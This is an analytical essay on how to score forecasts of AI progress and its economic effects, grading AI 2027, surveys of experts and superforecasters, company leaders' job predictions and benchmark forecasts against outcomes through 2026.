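Suppose a forecaster said in 2024 that AI did 2% of all translation and would do half of it by 2030. The share should reach 18% in 2026 if it rises by the same number of percentage points each year, but only about 6% if it grows by the same percentage each year. A share of 6% in 2026 would therefore count against the first path and support the second, so the forecaster has to state the path as well as the end point.

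Capability and economic effect also need separate scores, because AI might translate contracts perfectly in 2026 while law firms go on paying human translators.

Some claims are too vague to score. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) quotes Sam Altman's prediction that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. The prediction gives no date or number of jobs, so almost any future would fit it. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something specific to test. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and seldom update the predictions they do make.

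A simple way to score a forecast with dated milestones is to divide the time it allowed for a milestone by the time the milestone took, which gives the pace of progress relative to the forecast. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months instead of two, so progress on this milestone was a third of the predicted pace.

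Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models in 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so these answers score 0.26 on average, slightly worse than always answering 50%. However, three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

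The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 of them, or 48%, as full hits. This hit rate is of limited use on its own, because 48% could be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published its first grades of the scenario's predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The organisation preferred to average by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown roughly as predicted.

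By August, when more of 2026 could be graded, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The table lists some of the scenario's claims from both rounds of grading, along with one due at the end of this year.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | For when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
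| Leading company's revenue at $18 billion a year | 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its US rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects and gives priority to getting chips | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against major criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Not achieved |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Possibly about 2.4 times |

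The last figure, the most important and least certain in the table, combines Cotra's assumptions with the 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress that METR's estimates for Anthropic imply. In their own comparison, the authors put this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

The earlier hits are weak evidence for the scenario's most distinctive claim, that progress becomes explosive in 2027. They come from the early part of the scenario, when progress is still gradual, and many people who reject that claim also expected better coding agents and higher revenue. Suppose someone who expects an explosion would have given the revenue target an 80% chance of being met, and someone who doesn't would have given it 70%. A reader who started at even odds should then raise the probability of an explosion only to about 53% once the target is met. Projecting the 65% pace forward also assumes that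 events will follow the scenario's course, only more slowly. At that pace the explosive year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, but nothing in the 2025 data shows that it will come at all.

Scoring the scenario is also different from scoring its authors, who expected different dates. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but Lifland expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland writes that 2030 now looks more accurate than December 2028, the date from the team's own model.

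### The authors' latest revision

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a long way, both earlier and later. The milestone in the table is the "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026, after moving later during 2025 | Late 2029 |
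| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Their upper bounds were about forty years apart, even though they had built a model together and watched the same evidence.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers working without people over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to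 automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Forecasters should change their minds when something they thought very unlikely seems to have happened. But the largest single reason for this change was METR's report, which rests partly on a guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the true speed-up is 1.3, which METR's range allows, much of the case for the new dates disappears. The new dates also rest on several extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. Some of these use Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, so they share a possible source of error.

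The forecasters want AI companies to slow down, and an early date strengthens their case, but they have published their misses. An outsider's *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* also grades the scenario separately, with a "Not Yet Testable" category that keeps unresolved claims from counting as hits or misses. The November forecast should be easy to grade by the end of 2027, except that it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone planning to score it should decide now what would count as a slowdown of that kind.

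### Company leaders on jobs, and forecasts of revenue

Dario Amodei's best-known economic forecast is easier to test than Altman's. According to Karger and colleagues, Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years. If US unemployment had risen steadily from 4% to 10% over that period, it would have reached nearly 6% by the end of 2026, but it has stayed near 4%. This doesn't mean the forecast has failed, because Amodei didn't say what path the rise would follow or how likely it was. The widening gap for young workers in exposed occupations is consistent with the forecast, but the Census Bureau found that about as many firms said AI had raised employment as said it had lowered it.

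Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them about capability. They know much less about how hospitals or insurers will use those models. They also sell the product, and when they warn that it will replace workers, they are also telling investors that it is powerful.

Revenue is the one economic measure with several dated forecasts. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The *AI 2027* forecast for OpenAI was slightly too low. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also predicted very fast progress, set its revenue forecast too high. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* finds revenue well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion.

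People who expect fast change do not always exaggerate AI's economic effects. Revenue is only indirect evidence of those effects, though, because customers can pay for AI without producing more.

### How the slow forecasts have done

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points of TFP growth a year is almost impossible to check yet. It implies that TFP will be about 0.2% higher by the end of 2026 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues put the gain so far at about 0.3%, but that figure depends on their assumptions, and revisions to the official data could be as large as either amount. Weak national statistics never contradict a slow forecast, so they are little evidence that Acemoglu is right and that a forecast of 0.2 or 0.3 points a year is wrong.

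The assumptions behind the estimate are easier to check. Acemoglu expected AI to save less on work that depends on context than on easily learned tasks. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes sceptics who drew a similar distinction and expected gains to be much harder to achieve in fields such as management and design.

Design now looks like a poor example. On the Remote Labor Index, which includes architecture and product design, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. But those projects come with complete briefs, and models still fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks and METR's most open-ended ones. Hardly any benchmarks test management. The assumption has therefore failed for some creative work that a client can specify in advance, but it has held up better for work that requires deciding what to do. These results measure what models can do and don't show how much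 money firms save.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses a formula similar to Acemoglu's with a much larger saving, and gets a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times his 0.66%. Most of that difference comes from changes to the formula. The paper leaves out Acemoglu's step of counting only the 23% of exposed tasks that are worth doing with AI. It also enters a 175% rise in output per hour where Acemoglu uses the fraction of cost saved, which would be 64%. With both corrections, the gain is about 1.7%. Better models would then raise Acemoglu's estimate to about two and a half times its size, which matters but is nowhere near rapid transformation.

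Some forecasts of capability have clearly been too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked AI experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implied that the task length would double about every seven months from the initial 1.5 hours. If it instead doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, it would reach about 7.6 hours by the end of the year, close to the eight hours that the median expert expected by 2030.

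People who follow AI research closely also expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Because neither Greenblatt nor METR is known for dismissing AI, their surprise is better evidence that 2026 was unusual than a sceptic's would be. However, Greenblatt's forecast would be correct if the true figure were at the low end of METR's range.

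### When experts expect AI to match professionals

The same panel also made forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

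News reports can easily leave out the assumption. Including the 80% moves the date by which experts give AGI an even chance from 2050 to roughly 2057, and lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to 20%. Questions about what a panel will one day agree on are also easy to misread. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute corrected an earlier report after a critic found such an error.

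*AI 2027* gives a 35 to 65% chance of something similar before 2028. Part of the gap comes from wording, since one weak occupation is enough to delay AGI under the institute's definition. Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings of the same definition can move survey dates by 10 to 15 years, which is too little to explain the whole difference. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and some members may since have changed their minds.

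A good record of forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to AI, either. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI has yet come true or failed in a way that could show whose judgment to trust.

### What people expect for the economy

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the typical official forecast of 2%.

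The survey then described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even under these conditions, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. Participants were told that law, social norms or technical problems could delay adoption, and the economists cited such delays and the history of earlier technologies as reasons for caution.

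*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic's staff and the US public expect of AI. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees took part in August, and Anthropic used their answers in its economic model to calculate growth in 2030.

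| Whose expectations | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | US GDP growth, all things considered | 2.5% a year |
| Economists | US GDP growth by 2050 in the rapid scenario | 3.5% a year |
| US adults | US GDP growth in 2030, calculated from their answers | 5.4% |
| Anthropic staff | US GDP growth in 2030, calculated from their answers | 17.1% |
| Executives in four countries | Productivity gain from AI at their own firm | 1.4% over three years |
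| US executives only | Productivity gain from AI at their own firm | 2.25% over three years |

The model calculated the 5.4% and 17.1% growth figures from people's estimates of how much time AI saves and how much work it will do. When Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly, the public and AI company employees both gave 2.5%. The samples and dates differ, but a gap this large suggests that many people don't connect their beliefs about AI at work with the national economy. They may not have worked out what their beliefs imply for growth, or they may expect delays that the model leaves out.

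The two studies also reach different conclusions about why forecasts differ. Sacher and colleagues find that staff and the public expect similar unemployment from a given amount of automation, and disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Both findings can be true, because economists know many more reasons why very capable AI might have little effect.

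Anthropic's staff work with stronger models than the public can use, but many of them are programmers, whose work suits AI unusually well. They also chose to join an AI company and may profit from its success. The economists came from top departments and from research on AI and the economy. They know that growth has long been steady, which could make them slow to recognise a break from that pattern.

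Yotzov and colleagues asked executives only about their own firms because, they argued, nobody knows enough to predict AI's effects everywhere. The 1.4% productivity gain the executives expected works out at just under 0.5 points a year, and the US figure at about 0.75. Both are far above Acemoglu's estimate, even allowing for the difference between labour productivity and TFP, and close to a boom forecast. But half of the expected gain comes from employing 0.7% fewer people, whereas employees in the United States expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives are probably the better guide because they decide whom to hire, though they may want to justify money they have already spent on AI.

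### Has capability run ahead of forecasts and the economy behind them?

The record supports the first half of this idea for 2026 but not for 2025. The 421 forecasters predicted end-of-2025 scores on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
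| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results beat the forecast, but two of those did so by very little. Even if each result were equally likely to land above or below its forecast, four or more would land above 19% of the time. The benchmarks also aren't independent, since one better model raises scores on all of them at once. The forecasters were far from typical. Most were early in their careers, they were recruited largely through one organisation's newsletter and social media, and half expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. A more sceptical group might have done worse, although within this group, people who expected this to happen later did about as well as the others.

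The second half of the idea has less support. Revenue beat most forecasts, unemployment has not risen as Amodei's warning would suggest, and hardly anyone who expects explosive growth made a GDP forecast for 2026. Economic forecasts can also look too high because the effects they predict come later. If AI takes five years to spread through firms, the models of 2026 will have most of their effect around 2031, and scoring forecasts today mainly measures the effects of models from 2023 and 2024.

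A forecaster's error over one year is not a reliable guide to their error over decades. The experts who underestimated time horizons in spring 2026 could be just as wrong about 2050, or they could be right because the last few occupations prove very hard to automate. Over nine months of very fast progress, their average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on the institute's ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9.
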